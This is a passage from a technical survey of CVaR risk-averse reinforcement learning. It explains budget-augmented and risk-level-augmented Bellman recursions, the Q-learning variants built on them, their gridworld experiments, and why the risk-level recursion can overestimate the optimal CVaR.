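The learner receives credit for setting a high threshold and is penalized one step later if the reward falls short of it. Maximizing the expected sum of these modified rewards solves the original problem. Yu and Shen prove that the Bellman operator for the modified problem is a contraction. The operator contains only an ordinary expectation, so one sampled transition gives an unbiased target, and standard Q-learning applies once the thresholds are restricted to a finite grid. Yu and Shen also trained a deep Q-network on a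 10-state MDP and a 7-state random walk with α = 0.05, and found that risk aversion could reduce the variance of the results.

The objective is time consistent, but it barely penalizes the risk of bad outcomes that persist. Suppose a fair coin sends the learner permanently either to a state with a reward of 1 at every step or to one with a reward of 0. Nested CVaR at α = 0.5 gives this gamble a value of 0. Under Yu and Shen's objective, only the first reward after the coin toss is uncertain given the preceding state, so all later rewards count at their expected value of 0.5. With γ = 0.98 and all the weight on CVaR, the gamble has a value of about 24.0, compared with a risk-neutral value of 24.5.

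The method also adds η, the threshold from the previous step, to the state because the penalty depends on it. The Q-function therefore takes both s and η as inputs, and the best action can depend on both.

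## Adding a running budget to the state

Nested methods change the objective, but a learner can optimize the CVaR of the whole return directly if the state is enlarged. In 2011, Bäuerle and Ott showed in *Markov Decision Processes with Average-Value-at-Risk Criteria* (average value-at-risk is another name for CVaR) that the state needs only one extra number, a running budget that compares the reward collected so far with a threshold. Their recursion is exact when the model is known, but it gives a Q-learner very little to learn from. A 2026 reformulation solves this problem.

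### Splitting the problem in two

By the primal form, the best achievable CVaR is the largest value of

η − (1/α) E_π[(η − Z)₊]

over all policies π and all thresholds η. The order of two maximizations does not matter, so the planner can fix η, find the best policy for it, and choose η at the end:

sup over η of { η − (1/α) min over π of E_π[(η − Z)₊] }.

The inner problem is to find the policy with the smallest expected shortfall below a fixed threshold. Its objective is an ordinary expectation, so the tower property holds again and dynamic programming works. The outer problem is to search over the threshold, which is a single number.

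We write the starting budget as z = −η. With x₋ = max(−x, 0), the shortfall (η − Z)₊ becomes (Z + z)₋. A positive budget is the amount the learner can lose before a shortfall begins, and a negative budget is the amount it still has to earn to avoid one.

### Why the state and the budget are enough

Write the return as Z = r + γZ′, where r is the first reward and Z′ is the return from the next state onwards. Then

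(Z + z)₋ = (r + z + γZ′)₋ = γ (Z′ + z′)₋, where z′ = (r + z)/γ.

After one step, the learner therefore faces the same kind of problem, starting from state s′ with budget z′. Dividing by γ converts the budget to the next step's units. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 one step later is worth 9 now, so a gap of 9 now becomes 10 at the next step.

If two histories lead to the same state s and budget z, the possible futures and the shortfall to minimize are also the same, so the same action is best after both. Bäuerle and Ott prove by induction on the horizon that no history-dependent policy has a smaller expected shortfall than the best policy that depends only on s and z. For discounted problems without a final step, they show that a stationary policy on the pair (s, z) is optimal. They call the budget a "sufficient statistic" of the history. Distributional methods can use the same variable, which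 *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (Ávila Pires, 2025) calls "stock".

In the earlier example with two lotteries, the best threshold at α = 0.5 was 100, so the starting budget is −100. It stays at −100 after a first reward of 0 and rises to 0 after a first reward of 100. The environment's state is the same in both cases, but the budget differs, so a Markov policy on the state and budget can choose A after a reward of 0 and B after a reward of 100.

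The budget also helps explain why static CVaR is time inconsistent. A learner that carries its budget forward keeps to its plan, and departs from it only if it discards the budget and applies CVaR afresh. Bäuerle and Ott suggest that a decision maker could express risk aversion by fixing the threshold instead of α. The plan is then time consistent with respect to the updated thresholds, and the outer search is unnecessary.

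### One solution for every α

The risk level α appears only in the outer search, where it determines the starting budget. Solving the inner problem for every budget therefore solves the CVaR problem for every α. In the two-lottery example, the same table of best actions gives the following policies.

| α | Best starting budget | Choice after 0 | Choice after 100 | CVaR of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
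| 0.25 | −10 to 0 | B | either | 0 |
| 0.5 | −100 | A | B | 25 |
| 1 | −200 or lower | A | A | 75 |

At α = 0.25, the choice after a good start doesn't matter, because even A's worst payoff leaves a total of 50, which is outside the worst quarter. At α = 1, every outcome falls short of the threshold, so minimizing the expected shortfall is the same as maximizing the mean.

The outer search can be difficult because its objective need not be concave in η. The primal expression is concave for each fixed policy, but the maximum over policies may not be. In the example at α = 0.5, the outer objective rises to 5 at η = 10, stays flat until η is about 33, and then climbs to its peak of 25 at η = 100. A search that started from 0 and stopped when it no longer improved would return 5. Bäuerle and Ott warn that the objective is not well shaped in general, but they also show that the absolute value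 of its slope never exceeds (1 + α)/α. Checking a fine enough set of thresholds therefore finds a nearly optimal one.

They illustrate the method with a gambler who starts with a capital of 5 and plays five games, each with an 80% chance of winning. Before each game, the gambler bets any whole amount up to the current capital. They computed the inner solution once, used it to find the best policy for each of twelve values of α, and simulated each policy 100,000 times. The table below gives the estimated CVaR of the final capital for four of these policies.

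| Policy optimal for | α = 0.877 | α = 0.508 | α = 0.124 | α = 0.025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α = 0.877 | 36.91 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| α = 0.508 | 17.65 | 12.31 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| α = 0.124 | 6.82 | 6.68 | 5.70 | 2.16 |
| α = 0.025 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 |

The policy for α = 0.877 bets everything every time and ends with either 160 or nothing. The policy for α = 0.025 never bets. Each policy does best at the risk level it was chosen for, by a large margin.

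### Why the original recursion is hard to learn from

*Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria* (Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2015) trains policies from sampled experience on a state that tracks cumulative cost. It treats CVaR as a constraint, adjusts the policy's parameters by gradient steps, and proves convergence to locally optimal policies. A Q-learning version would aim for the global optimum, but it needs a Bellman operator that works on an ordinary table.

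For rewards, Bäuerle and Ott's operator is

(Tv)(s,z) = max_a γ E[ v(s′, (r + z)/γ) ].

It contains no reward term, so in a problem with a final step, the only learning signal is the shortfall at the end. Muni, Taboga and colleagues (2026) point out two consequences for a learner in *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* (L-infinity is the space of bounded functions).

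One is delay. Even if the environment gives informative rewards at every step, the learner gets no signal about whether they add up to a shortfall until the trajectory ends, and it must then determine which actions were responsible. In a problem with no end, it never gets that signal.

The other is a wrong answer. The function that equals zero everywhere satisfies v = Tv, and it is the only bounded solution because T is a contraction on the bounded functions. A learner that starts with a table of zeros computes a target of zero after every transition and never changes an entry. A table with other starting values decays to zero, because each application of T multiplies the bound on the size of its entries by γ.

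This argument does not apply to the correct value function, but only because that function is unbounded. Suppose a single state gives a reward of −1 at every step, with γ = 0.9, so that the return is −10. With a budget of 5, the shortfall is 5. One step later, the budget is (5 − 1)/0.9, or about 4.4, and the shortfall is 5/0.9, or about 5.6. Each step divides the shortfall by 0.9, so it exceeds 500 after 44 steps. This growth exactly cancels the discounting, but a bounded table cannot reproduce it.

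Bäuerle and Ott avoid the problem by restricting the functions they allow. For rewards that are never positive, a function must not decrease as z rises, must change by at most 1 per unit of z, must equal z plus a state-dependent constant when z is negative, and must equal zero when z is large enough to rule out a shortfall. On this set, T is a contraction and the correct value function is its unique fixed point. A planner can start inside the set, for example with −z₋, and stay there. A learner cannot easily stay there if it updates one entry at a time from noisy samples or clips the budget to a finite range. If every episode ends, the final shortfall determines the value at the last step, so zero is no longer a solution, but the delay remains.

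### Charging for the shortfall as it builds up

Muni and colleagues keep the same budget and add a reward at every step:

r̃ = z₋ − (r + z)₋.

The term z₋ is how far the budget is below zero before the reward arrives, and (r + z)₋ is how far it is below zero afterwards. A loss does not count if the budget covers it, and counts in full if the budget is already negative.

Suppose the budget is 5 and the next two rewards are −10 and −1. The first reward gives r + z = −5, so r̃ = 0 − 5 = −5, and the new budget is −5/γ. The budget is already below zero when the second reward arrives, so r̃ = 5/γ − (5/γ + 1) = −1. The original return is −10 − γ, a loss that exceeds the budget of 5 by 5 + γ. The discounted sum of the two new rewards is −5 − γ, which is the negative of that shortfall.

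This works for every trajectory because the sum telescopes. By the update rule, (r + z)₋ = γ(z′)₋, so the new reward at time t, discounted to the start, is

γᵗ(z_t)₋ − γᵗ⁺¹(z_{t+1})₋.

Each term cancels part of the next, and over the whole trajectory the sum is z₋ − (Z + z)₋. The first part depends only on the starting budget, which no action can change, so maximizing the new rewards minimizes the expected shortfall. This is potential-based reward shaping, where the extra reward is the discounted change in a function of the state, here −z₋.

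With the new reward, the Bellman operator becomes

(T̄v)(s,z) = max_a { r̃ + γ E[ v(s′, (r + z)/γ) ] }.

Muni and colleagues prove that T̄ is a contraction with factor γ on all bounded functions, and that its unique fixed point is

v̄⋆(s,z) = max over π of E_π[ z₋ − (Z + z)₋ ].

The contraction proof is the usual one, since r̃ cancels when the operator acts on two different functions. The important change is that the right answer is now bounded. It differs from the original value function by z₋, which is exactly the part that grows without limit, and it never exceeds r_max/(1 − γ) in size, where r_max is the largest absolute reward. The best CVaR from the initial state s₀ follows from it as

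sup over z of { (1/α)( v̄⋆(s₀,z) − z₋ ) − z }.

In the example with a reward of −1 at every step, a budget of 5 absorbs the first six penalties. The seventh takes the budget below zero, and every later penalty counts in full. The learner therefore receives a signal from the seventh step onwards, and the value is correctly −5.

The theorem also shows that the learner can clip the budget z to the range from −r_max/(1 − γ) to r_max/(1 − γ) without losing anything. No sequence of rewards can cause a shortfall when z is at or above the upper limit, so the value there is zero. When z is at or below the lower limit, every trajectory falls short and the value is the ordinary risk-neutral one.

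### Rounding the budget to a grid

The budget is still continuous within that range, but a table can hold only finitely many entries, so Muni and colleagues use evenly spaced budgets and round each new budget to a neighbouring grid point. They always round down on a lower grid and up on an upper grid.

The rounding directions are useful if no reward is positive. Under this assumption a larger cushion can only help, so v̄⋆ never decreases as z rises. Rounding down then underestimates the value, rounding up overestimates it, and the truth lies in between. Each estimate is within

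γΔ/(1 − γ)

of the truth, where Δ is the width of the grid. The formula has a simple explanation. Rounding at step t moves the budget by less than Δ, which is worth at most γᵗΔ at the start, and the sum of γᵗΔ over all steps from t = 1 is γΔ/(1 − γ).

The formula for CVaR multiplies v̄⋆ by 1/α, so the error bound for CVaR is γΔ/((1 − γ)α). If the learner acts on the solution of the lower grid and rounds its own budget down as it goes, the true CVaR of its behaviour is at least as high as the lower estimate. Solving both grids therefore gives a policy, a lower bound on its CVaR, and an upper bound on the CVaR of any policy.

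The bound is loose for small α. If rewards lie between −10 and 0 and γ = 0.9, returns span 100. With a grid width of 0.1 and α = 0.05, the bound is 9 × 0.1/0.05 = 18, almost a fifth of that range. Reducing it to 1 would require a width of about 0.0056, or about 18,000 grid points for budgets between 0 and 100. Budgets below 0 don't need grid points here because no reward is positive. Once the budget reaches zero, it can never become positive again, so the value at zero and at every lower budget is the risk-neutral value.

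The assumption that rewards are non-positive can be met by subtracting the largest possible reward from every reward. In an infinite-horizon discounted problem, this shifts every return by the same constant, and CVaR is translation invariant, so the ranking of policies stays the same. The subtraction must also apply in absorbing states, because otherwise it would penalize long trajectories more than short ones. If all rewards are non-negative, the two grids swap roles. With mixed signs and no shift, the proof still bounds the size of the error in v̄⋆ but no longer gives its direction.

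### Static CVaR Q-learning

On the grid, the problem is an ordinary risk-neutral MDP whose states are pairs (s, z), so Q-learning applies. The table has an entry q(s,z,a) for every state, budget and action. The algorithm of Muni and colleagues works as follows.

1. At the start of an episode, the learner draws a budget at random from the grid.
2. It usually takes the action with the largest entry for its current state and budget, and sometimes a random one.
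3. It observes the reward r and the next state s′.
4. For every budget z on the grid, and not only its own, it computes r̃ and the rounded next budget z′, and moves q(s,z,a) towards r̃ + γ max_b q(s′,z′,b).
5. It updates its own budget and continues from s′.

Step 4 is valid because the probabilities of r and s′ depend only on s and a, not on the budget, so one transition is a fair sample for every budget. With 5,000 budgets, a single transition produces 5,000 updates. This requires more computation but no extra experience.

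After training, the user chooses α and searches the grid for the starting budget z that maximizes −z + (1/α)( max_a q(s₀,z,a) − z₋ ). The learner then acts greedily from that budget. The user can change α without retraining by repeating the search.

The table converges with probability 1 to the exact solution of the gridded problem under the same step-size and visit conditions as in Watkins and Dayan's theorem. The visits need to cover only states and actions, since step 4 covers the budgets. Plain Q-learning on the larger MDP would also have to visit every budget in every state, including some that are hard to reach.

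The proof is short because the bias that complicates nested CVaR does not arise. Huang and Haskell's learner has to estimate a threshold, but here the table has separate entries for each possible threshold. For a fixed budget, the target contains only an expectation over next states, so a single sampled transition gives an unbiased estimate of it.

The learner converges to the solution for the chosen grid, so longer training does not remove the rounding error. The theorem also gives no rate of convergence, but later work bounds the number of episodes needed to learn on this state space.

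### Results in a gridworld

Muni and colleagues tested the algorithm on a robot that crosses a four-by-five grid. The reward is −1 for each step, −10 for stepping into a crater and 0 at the goal, which is absorbing. The robot moves in the intended direction with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips sideways or backwards. The discount factor is 0.9. The algorithm used 5,000 budgets between −110 and 110, so its table had 400,000 entries for 20 cells and 4 actions. The researchers trained it for 75,000 episodes with each of 10 random seeds and measured each resulting policy over 10,000 test episodes, at values of α from 0.01 to 1.

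Comparing Q-learning with value iteration, which uses the true transition probabilities and the same grid, directly tests the convergence theorem. The learned values stopped changing relative to the value-iteration solution after about 50,000 training iterations. The resulting policies agreed closely at most risk levels, but for α between 0.5 and 0.6 Q-learning deviated slightly and varied more between seeds. In this range the best policy switches from a corridor along the bottom of the grid to a longer, safer route. The two routes presumably have almost the same CVaR there, so a small error in the table is enough to change which one Q-learning chooses.

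For small α, both algorithms achieved a higher CVaR than the risk-neutral policy, and the robot entered fewer craters as α fell. The crater counts are discounted, like the objective. Entering a crater ten steps after the start lowers the return by only about 3.5, so a policy with the best possible CVaR can still carry a fair amount of risk late in an episode.

The experiment also suggests that the error bound is pessimistic. At the experiment's grid width of 0.044, the bound for α = 0.01 is about 40. In a separate test, Muni and colleagues solved the lower and upper grids at increasing resolutions and compared the results with a reference solution on 10,000 budgets. One estimate stayed below the reference and the other above it, and both approached it as the grid became finer.

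The theorem requires the squared step sizes to have a finite sum, but training used a step-size floor of 0.0001, which makes that sum infinite. This probably had no effect, because a state-action pair reaches the floor only after about a million visits, or more than 13 per episode. The lack of a learner trained on the original end-of-episode signal is a larger gap in the evidence. The experiment confirms that the new algorithm finds the right answer in a small world, but it does not measure how much the redistributed rewards speed up learning.

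### A finite-horizon alternative with two functions

Kim and Min (2026), in *Predictive CVaR Q-Learning*, do make such a comparison, with a different way of spreading the signal over time. They consider undiscounted problems with a fixed number of steps and track the remaining threshold y = −z. Let R be the total reward from the current step to the end. Their learner stores two functions for each state, threshold and action:

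- the tail probability g, which is the probability that R ≤ y;
- the tail value f, which is the expected value of R counted only when R ≤ y, and as zero otherwise.

The expected shortfall is yg − f, so the best action has the largest f − yg. In the two-lottery example, the threshold y is 100 after a first reward of 0. Lottery A then has g = 1 and f = 25, so its expected shortfall is 100 × 1 − 25 = 75, as found earlier.

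Both functions have a one-step recursion:

f(s,y,a) = E[ f(s′, y − r, a′) + r g(s′, y − r, a′) ] and g(s,y,a) = E[ g(s′, y − r, a′) ],

where a′ is the next action. Each reward thus counts in proportion to the probability that the trajectory will end in the tail. Kim and Min prove a Bellman optimality equation and show that acting greedily on the f and g of any policy never makes its CVaR worse. They do not prove that the learned functions converge. They also assume that no single value of the remaining return has positive probability. The recursion itself holds without this assumption, as the lottery example illustrates, but g can then jump as y changes, which makes it harder to approximate.

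The baseline is a Q-learner on the same augmented state that receives only the final shortfall. In a small decision tree at α = 0.1, the best possible CVaR is 2.50 and the risk-neutral policy achieves 1.96. The two-function learner reached 2.45 and improved steadily over 10 trials, while the baseline fluctuated and settled on a worse policy. In an 8-by-10 gridworld, the two-function learner reached −55.84, about halfway between the risk-neutral policy at −58.37 and the optimum at −53.34.

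The comparison supports using a signal at every step, but it may not isolate the signal's effect. The two-function learner also varies its starting threshold at random during training, while the baseline, as Kim and Min describe it, always starts from its current best estimate. They acknowledge that the baseline would also reach the optimal policy under ideal conditions.

Exploration mattered a great deal in the larger gridworld. Improving outcomes that are already above the threshold does not raise a CVaR learner's objective, so the learner can settle on an overly cautious policy and never find a better one. Without initial training on data from a risk-neutral policy, the two-function learner failed to find the best route, even with random starting thresholds. With that training, it found a safe route, and did so faster and more consistently when the starting thresholds were random.

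## Adding a risk level to the state

A risk level always lies between 0 and 1, whereas the range of a running budget depends on the problem, because it has to cover every shortfall that the rewards can produce. A risk level should also make the best CVaR for a chosen α easier to find. With a table over budgets, finding it requires a search for the best starting budget, but a table over risk levels should hold it in the entry for the initial state and level α. One table would then cover every risk level and every starting state. Godbout and Durand trace many algorithms back to this idea, which is based on the dual form of CVaR.

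### Splitting CVaR by changing the risk level

The two-stage version of lottery A showed that CVaR does not split if the learner applies the same α in every next state. Pflug and Pichler (2015), in *Time Consistent Decisions and Temporal Decomposition of Coherent Risk Functionals*, proved that it splits exactly if α can change with the next state. For a fixed policy with return Z, their decomposition is

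CVaR_α(Z) = min over ξ of Σ P(s′) ξ(s′) CVaR_{αξ(s′)}(Z | s′),

where each factor ξ(s′) lies between 0 and 1/α and the distorted probabilities P(s′)ξ(s′) sum to one. Each factor appears twice: it changes the weight of the next state, and it changes the risk level there from α to αξ(s′).

In the two-stage lottery, a fair coin leads to state U, which pays −50 with probability 0.4 and 100 otherwise, or to state V, which pays 10. At α = 0.5, the minimizing factors are 0.8 for U and 1.2 for V, so the new risk levels are 0.4 and 0.6. The CVaR at level 0.4 in U is −50, and the CVaR in V is 10 at any level. The formula gives 0.5 × 0.8 × (−50) + 0.5 × 1.2 × 10 = −14, the correct CVaR for the whole lottery. Each state's new level is the share of trajectories through it that belong to the worst half overall, so the new levels always average to α under the true probabilities.

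A small example by Pflug and Pichler shows that changing the level also removes the time inconsistency of CVaR. Two plans each have four equally likely payoffs, and the initial risk level is 2/3. The first stage reveals which pair of payoffs remains possible.

| | Plan 1 | Plan 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Payoffs in the upper branch | −52, −28 | −59, −11 |
| Payoffs in the lower branch | −60, 0 | −59, −7 |
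| CVaR at the start, level 2/3 | −49 | −47 |
| Upper branch, level still 2/3 | −46 | −47 |
| Lower branch, level still 2/3 | −45 | −46 |
| Upper branch, level 5/6 | −42.4 | −39.8 |
| Lower branch, level 1/2 | −60 | −59 |

At a constant level of 2/3, plan 1 looks better in both branches even though plan 2 is better overall. With the adjusted levels, plan 2 is better in both branches, matching the overall ranking. However, the right levels depend on the payoffs of the plan being evaluated, and Pflug and Pichler stress that a decision maker could not fix them in advance as a rule.

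### An adversary with a limited budget

In *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*, Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015) interpret the factors as the moves of an adversary who distorts the transition probabilities to lower the expected return. At each step, the adversary multiplies the probability of each next state by a factor, and the product of these factors along any trajectory may not exceed 1/α. They prove that the lowest expected return the adversary can force equals the static CVaR at level α.

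The risk level records how much of this distortion budget is left. After a factor of ξ(s′), the adversary can still multiply later probabilities by up to 1/(αξ(s′)), the reciprocal of the new risk level. In the two-stage lottery, the adversary starts with a budget of 2. The factor of 1.2 on the transition to V leaves about 1.67, and the factor of 0.8 on the transition to U leaves 2.5, just enough to make the payoff of −50 certain there.

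The changing level reproduces the best policy in the earlier two-lottery example at α = 0.5. One optimal move for the adversary is to double the probability of the first reward of 0. That uses up the budget, so the level is 1 after a reward of 0, and the learner picks A for its higher mean. After a reward of 100, the level is 0, and the learner picks B for its better worst case.

### Value iteration on states and risk levels

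To search for a policy as well as evaluate one, Chow and colleagues added a maximum over actions. For rewards, their Bellman operator is

(Tv)(s,y) = max_a min_ξ Σ P(s′|s,a) ξ(s′) [ r(s,a,s′) + γ v(s′, yξ(s′)) ],

where the factors lie between 0 and 1/y and the distorted probabilities again sum to one. The learner starts at level α and takes the maximizing action. After moving to s′, it multiplies its level by the minimizing ξ(s′) and continues.

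The operator is a contraction, so value iteration converges to a unique fixed point. Chow and colleagues claimed that this fixed point gives the highest CVaR any history-dependent policy can achieve for every state and risk level, and that the greedy policy achieves it. Hau and colleagues refuted this optimality claim with a counterexample in 2023, but the decomposition remains valid for evaluating a fixed policy.

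### Interpolating between risk levels

Because the risk level is continuous, the algorithm stores values at a finite set of levels and interpolates between them. It interpolates the product y·v(s,y), because y·CVaR_y is piecewise linear in y when the return has finitely many possible values. For lottery A, the product falls from 0 at y = 0 to −10 at y = 0.2, then rises to −5 at y = 0.7 and 25 at y = 1. Interpolating linearly between these four levels represents the lottery exactly.

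The product is also convex in y for rewards, and the operator preserves convexity. The adversary's problem is therefore a convex minimization, which interpolation turns into a linear program. But straight lines between points on a convex curve lie on or above the curve, so a coarse set of levels makes the estimates too optimistic. With only the levels 0, 0.5 and 1, the interpolated CVaR of lottery A at level 0.2 is −14 instead of the true −50. The inequality that Chow and colleagues state for costs also puts the estimated cost at or below the true one, although they call their estimate conservative.

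Recovering v from the product means dividing by y, which magnifies errors at small levels. The algorithm therefore spaces its positive levels logarithmically, with each level θ times the one before. If the value at the smallest positive level is within ε of the worst-case value at level 0, the claimed error is at most of order

γ/(1 − γ) · ((θ − 1) + ε).

The theorem measures this error against the best achievable CVaR. Without the optimality claim, the argument still bounds the distance from the exact fixed point of T.

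In the experiment, a robot crosses a 64-by-53 grid with 80 obstacles. The penalty is 1 for each move and 40 for hitting an obstacle, which also ends the run. With probability 0.05, the robot moves to a random neighbouring cell. The discount factor is 0.95, and the table has 21 risk levels with θ = 2.067. The error bound is probably too loose to be informative at this resolution, since γ/(1 − γ) is 19 and θ − 1 is greater than 1. The smallest positive level is about one in a million, and only three levels (about 0.11, 0.23 and 0.48) lie between 0.1 and 1, the range most users would care about.

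Chow and colleagues also tested robustness to an inaccurate map. They computed policies on the original map, then moved each obstacle to a neighbouring cell with probability 0.5. Over 400 runs on 20 altered maps, the risk-neutral policy crashed more than 120 times, while the policy for α = 0.11 crashed 5 times. On successful runs, the cautious policy's average cost was only about 4% higher (18.9 compared with 18.1). The adversary theorem does not explain this encouraging result, because the adversary can only rescale the probabilities of events that were already possible, and moving an obstacle can make a crash possible in a cell that used to be safe.

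### Sorting instead of linear programs

The algorithm has to solve a minimization for every state, action and risk level in every sweep, which is more than a quarter of a million on this grid. Stanko and Macek (2019), in *Risk-averse Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, found a much cheaper way to do the same calculation. By definition, y·CVaR_y is the integral of the VaR over levels from 0 to y. Its derivative is therefore the quantile function:

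d/dy [ y CVaR_y(Z) ] = VaR_y(Z).

Each straight piece of the stored curve represents one possible return. Its slope is the return, and its width is the return's probability. For lottery A, the slopes are −50, 10 and 100, and the widths are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. The update for a state and action takes three steps.

1. Read off a return distribution for each next state from the slopes of its curve.
2. Discount these returns, add the rewards, and combine the distributions in proportion to the transition probabilities, sorted from worst to best.
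3. Add up the sorted returns, weighted by probability, until the total probability reaches y. The result is y·CVaR_y.

In the two-stage lottery, U contributes −50 with probability 0.2 and 100 with probability 0.3, and V contributes 10 with probability 0.5. Sorting these returns gives lottery A again. The probability-weighted sum of the worst half is −7, and dividing by 0.5 gives a CVaR of −14. This doesn't require a linear program because the adversary does best by using its budget on the lowest returns first, whichever state they occur in. The sorted list also gives the new risk level in each next state, which is the share of that state's distribution that falls in the tail.

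The returns from each next state are already sorted, so the sorting step only has to merge the lists. Stanko and Macek therefore describe the running time as linear in the number of transitions and stored levels, compared with polynomial time for the linear programs.

They tested the method on a 40-by-60 grid with 21 logarithmically spaced levels and the same step penalty, obstacle penalty and probability of a random move. A simple Python implementation converged in under 20 minutes, whereas Chow and colleagues needed about two hours with CPLEX, a highly optimized commercial solver. The times are not directly comparable because the earlier grid had about 40% more cells, but that alone does not explain the speed-up.

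### CVaR Q-learning

Value iteration needs the transition probabilities to combine the distributions. Stanko and Macek removed this requirement with CVaR Q-learning, which keeps two numbers for every state, action and risk level: an estimate η(s,a,y) of the VaR and an estimate C(s,a,y) of the CVaR. For a single sampled return x, the updates at level y are

η ← η + β [ 1 − (1/y) 1(η ≥ x) ]

C ← (1 − β) C + β [ η − (1/y)(η − x)₊ ],

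where 1(·) equals one if the condition holds and zero otherwise. As in Huang and Haskell's risk-aware Q-learning, the first update moves the threshold η towards the VaR, and the second averages the primal form of CVaR at that threshold. RaQL, however, works with one fixed α and a nested objective.

With N evenly spaced levels y₁, …, y_N, the full update after a transition from s to s′ works as follows.

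1. For each level, the learner finds the largest C(s′,b,y) over actions b.
2. It converts the resulting curve into N equally likely returns. If Cⱼ is the best CVaR at level j/N, the jth return is dⱼ = jCⱼ − (j − 1)Cⱼ₋₁.
3. For every pair of a level yᵢ and a return dⱼ, it updates η(s,a,yᵢ) and C(s,a,yᵢ) with the sample x = r + γdⱼ.

A single transition therefore supplies a distribution of samples. Over many visits, the next states occur in proportion to their true probabilities, so the learner can combine their distributions by averaging, without calculating the adversary's factors. When the levels are unevenly spaced, it weights each return by its probability and makes one averaged update per level.

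The number of levels again limits how accurately the learner can represent the tail. Suppose the next state offers only lottery A. With the two levels 0.5 and 1, the stored CVaRs are −14 and 25, and step 2 produces the returns −14 and 64. Their mean is correct, but they omit the payoff of −50. With ten levels, step 2 recovers the lottery exactly.

### Acting on a running threshold

The learned table contains values for every risk level, but the learner still needs a rule for acting on them. Stanko and Macek return to the primal form for this purpose. The learner first picks the action with the highest CVaR at level α and sets a threshold η to the VaR of that action's return. After each reward r, it updates the threshold to

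η ← (η − r)/γ

and then picks the action with the smallest expected shortfall below it. This threshold is Bäuerle and Ott's budget with the opposite sign. The method therefore learns with risk levels and acts with a budget, which it only has to remember, not store in the table.

If the learner knows the true return distributions of a stationary policy, following the rule provably gives a CVaR at least as high as that policy's. This holds because, with the threshold fixed at the old policy's VaR, choosing actions that reduce the expected shortfall raises the primal expression. Choosing the best threshold for the new policy then cannot lower it.

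Repeating this improvement may still not reach the best policy. In the two-lottery example at α = 0.5, a learner that starts with "always B" has a threshold of 10 under the paper's definition of VaR. With that threshold, B remains the best choice after a first reward of 0, so the CVaR stays at 5 although 25 is possible.

CVaR Q-learning also does not quite meet the theorem's condition. It picks the best action separately at each risk level, so its table may combine returns from several policies. The table also lacks the returns between stored levels, which Stanko and Macek estimate by linear interpolation. They call the resulting procedure a heuristic.

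### Results on a small grid

For the Q-learning experiment, Stanko and Macek shrank the grid to 10 by 15 because the goal was hard to find by chance. They trained for 10,000 episodes and report that the learner found the optimal policies for different values of α, with examples at 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 and 1. They also compared the returns of ordinary Q-learning and CVaR Q-learning at α = 0.1 over 10,000 simulated runs.

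During training, the learner chose a random action half the time and otherwise the action with the highest expected return. With less exploration, it rarely updated states away from the risk-neutral path and overfitted to the risk-neutral policy. A drawback of using one table for every α is that the learner needs experience of cautious routes as well as fast ones.

The step size started at 0.4 and shrank by 0.5% every ten episodes. Steps that shrink geometrically have a finite sum, so this schedule does not satisfy the conditions in Watkins and Dayan's theorem. The experiment shows that the method can work on a small problem, but it does not test convergence under the standard conditions.

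### Learning Ice Lake from pixels

The deep version replaces the two tables with a neural network that has an output for every action and risk level. Writing xⱼ = r + γdⱼ for the sampled returns, Stanko and Macek train the network to minimize the sum of two losses:

- the VaR loss, Σᵢ meanⱼ [ (xⱼ − ηᵢ)(yᵢ − 1(ηᵢ ≥ xⱼ)) ], which is smallest when ηᵢ is the quantile of the samples at level yᵢ;
- the CVaR loss, Σᵢ meanⱼ [ (ηᵢ − (1/yᵢ)(ηᵢ − xⱼ)₊ − Cᵢ)² ], which pulls Cᵢ towards the same target as in the tabular update.

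As in standard deep Q-learning, a second copy of the network supplies the values for the next state and changes only periodically. Only the CVaR outputs need a copy, because the learner builds the sampled returns only from those outputs.

They tested it on Ice Lake, a game they designed in which a character slides across a frozen lake towards a goal. The reward is −1 per second, 100 for reaching the goal and −50 for falling through the ice. A shortcut crosses thin ice, which breaks about 15% of the time. The safe route avoids the thin ice but takes longer. Before the time penalty and discounting, the shortcut's average payoff is 77.5, but its CVaR at α = 0.15 is −50.

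One network received the character's position and velocity, and another received only the image on the screen. Both learned the shortcut for a risk-neutral player and the detour for a risk-averse one. When the learner always acted for α = 1 during training, it quickly found the risk-neutral route and abandoned the others, so Stanko and Macek drew a new α at random for each episode. They also kept 30% of actions random, and limited the size of the gradient steps because the untrained network sometimes produced extreme return estimates.

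### Missing steps in the convergence proof

CVaR Q-learning has no convergence theorem, and Stanko and Macek list two gaps that a proof would have to close. The first concerns their proof that the sorting method solves the adversary's problem. It assumes return distributions with strictly increasing cumulative distribution functions and unbounded support, but finite tables represent discrete distributions, whose cumulative distribution functions rise in jumps. They suggest that a general proof may be necessary to establish convergence of the Q-learning version.

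The second gap concerns the paired updates of η and C. Earlier work proved that these estimates converge when the samples come from a continuous distribution, but CVaR Q-learning draws them from a finite set of returns. When the VaR is ambiguous, as it is for lottery B at level 0.5, the threshold has no single value to converge to. A proof would also have to allow for samples that change as the learner updates the values of the next states.

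Stanko and Macek list policy extraction as a separate open problem. They consider their threshold rule consistent in the limit, but leave open whether a better or even exact method exists for a table with finitely many risk levels.

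## Why the risk-level recursion can return the wrong CVaR policy

Chow and colleagues claimed that the risk-level recursion finds the best achievable CVaR, and most researchers in the area accepted this for eight years. Hau and colleagues disproved it with an example that contains a single decision.

### Where the argument breaks

For a fixed policy π, Pflug and Pichler's decomposition gives the exact CVaR as a minimum over the adversary's factors ξ. The best achievable CVaR is therefore

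max over π of { min over ξ of Σ P(s′) ξ(s′) CVaR_{αξ(s′)}(Z | s′, π) }.

The recursion computes something else:

min over ξ of { Σ P(s′) ξ(s′) max over π of CVaR_{αξ(s′)}(Z | s′, π) }.

In the true CVaR problem, the maximum is on the outside, so the learner commits to a policy and the adversary then picks the worst factors for it. The recursion puts the maximum on the inside, so the adversary moves first and the learner picks the best action for whatever risk level results. Moving second can only help the learner, so the recursion's value is never below the true optimum. The two values are equal only if the problem has a saddle point, meaning a policy and a set of factors that are each the best response to the other. Chow and colleagues' optimality proof moves the choice of policy from inside the adversary's problem to outside it without showing that a saddle point exists.

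Value iteration still converges, but its fixed point can be higher than the CVaR of any policy.

### A counterexample with one decision

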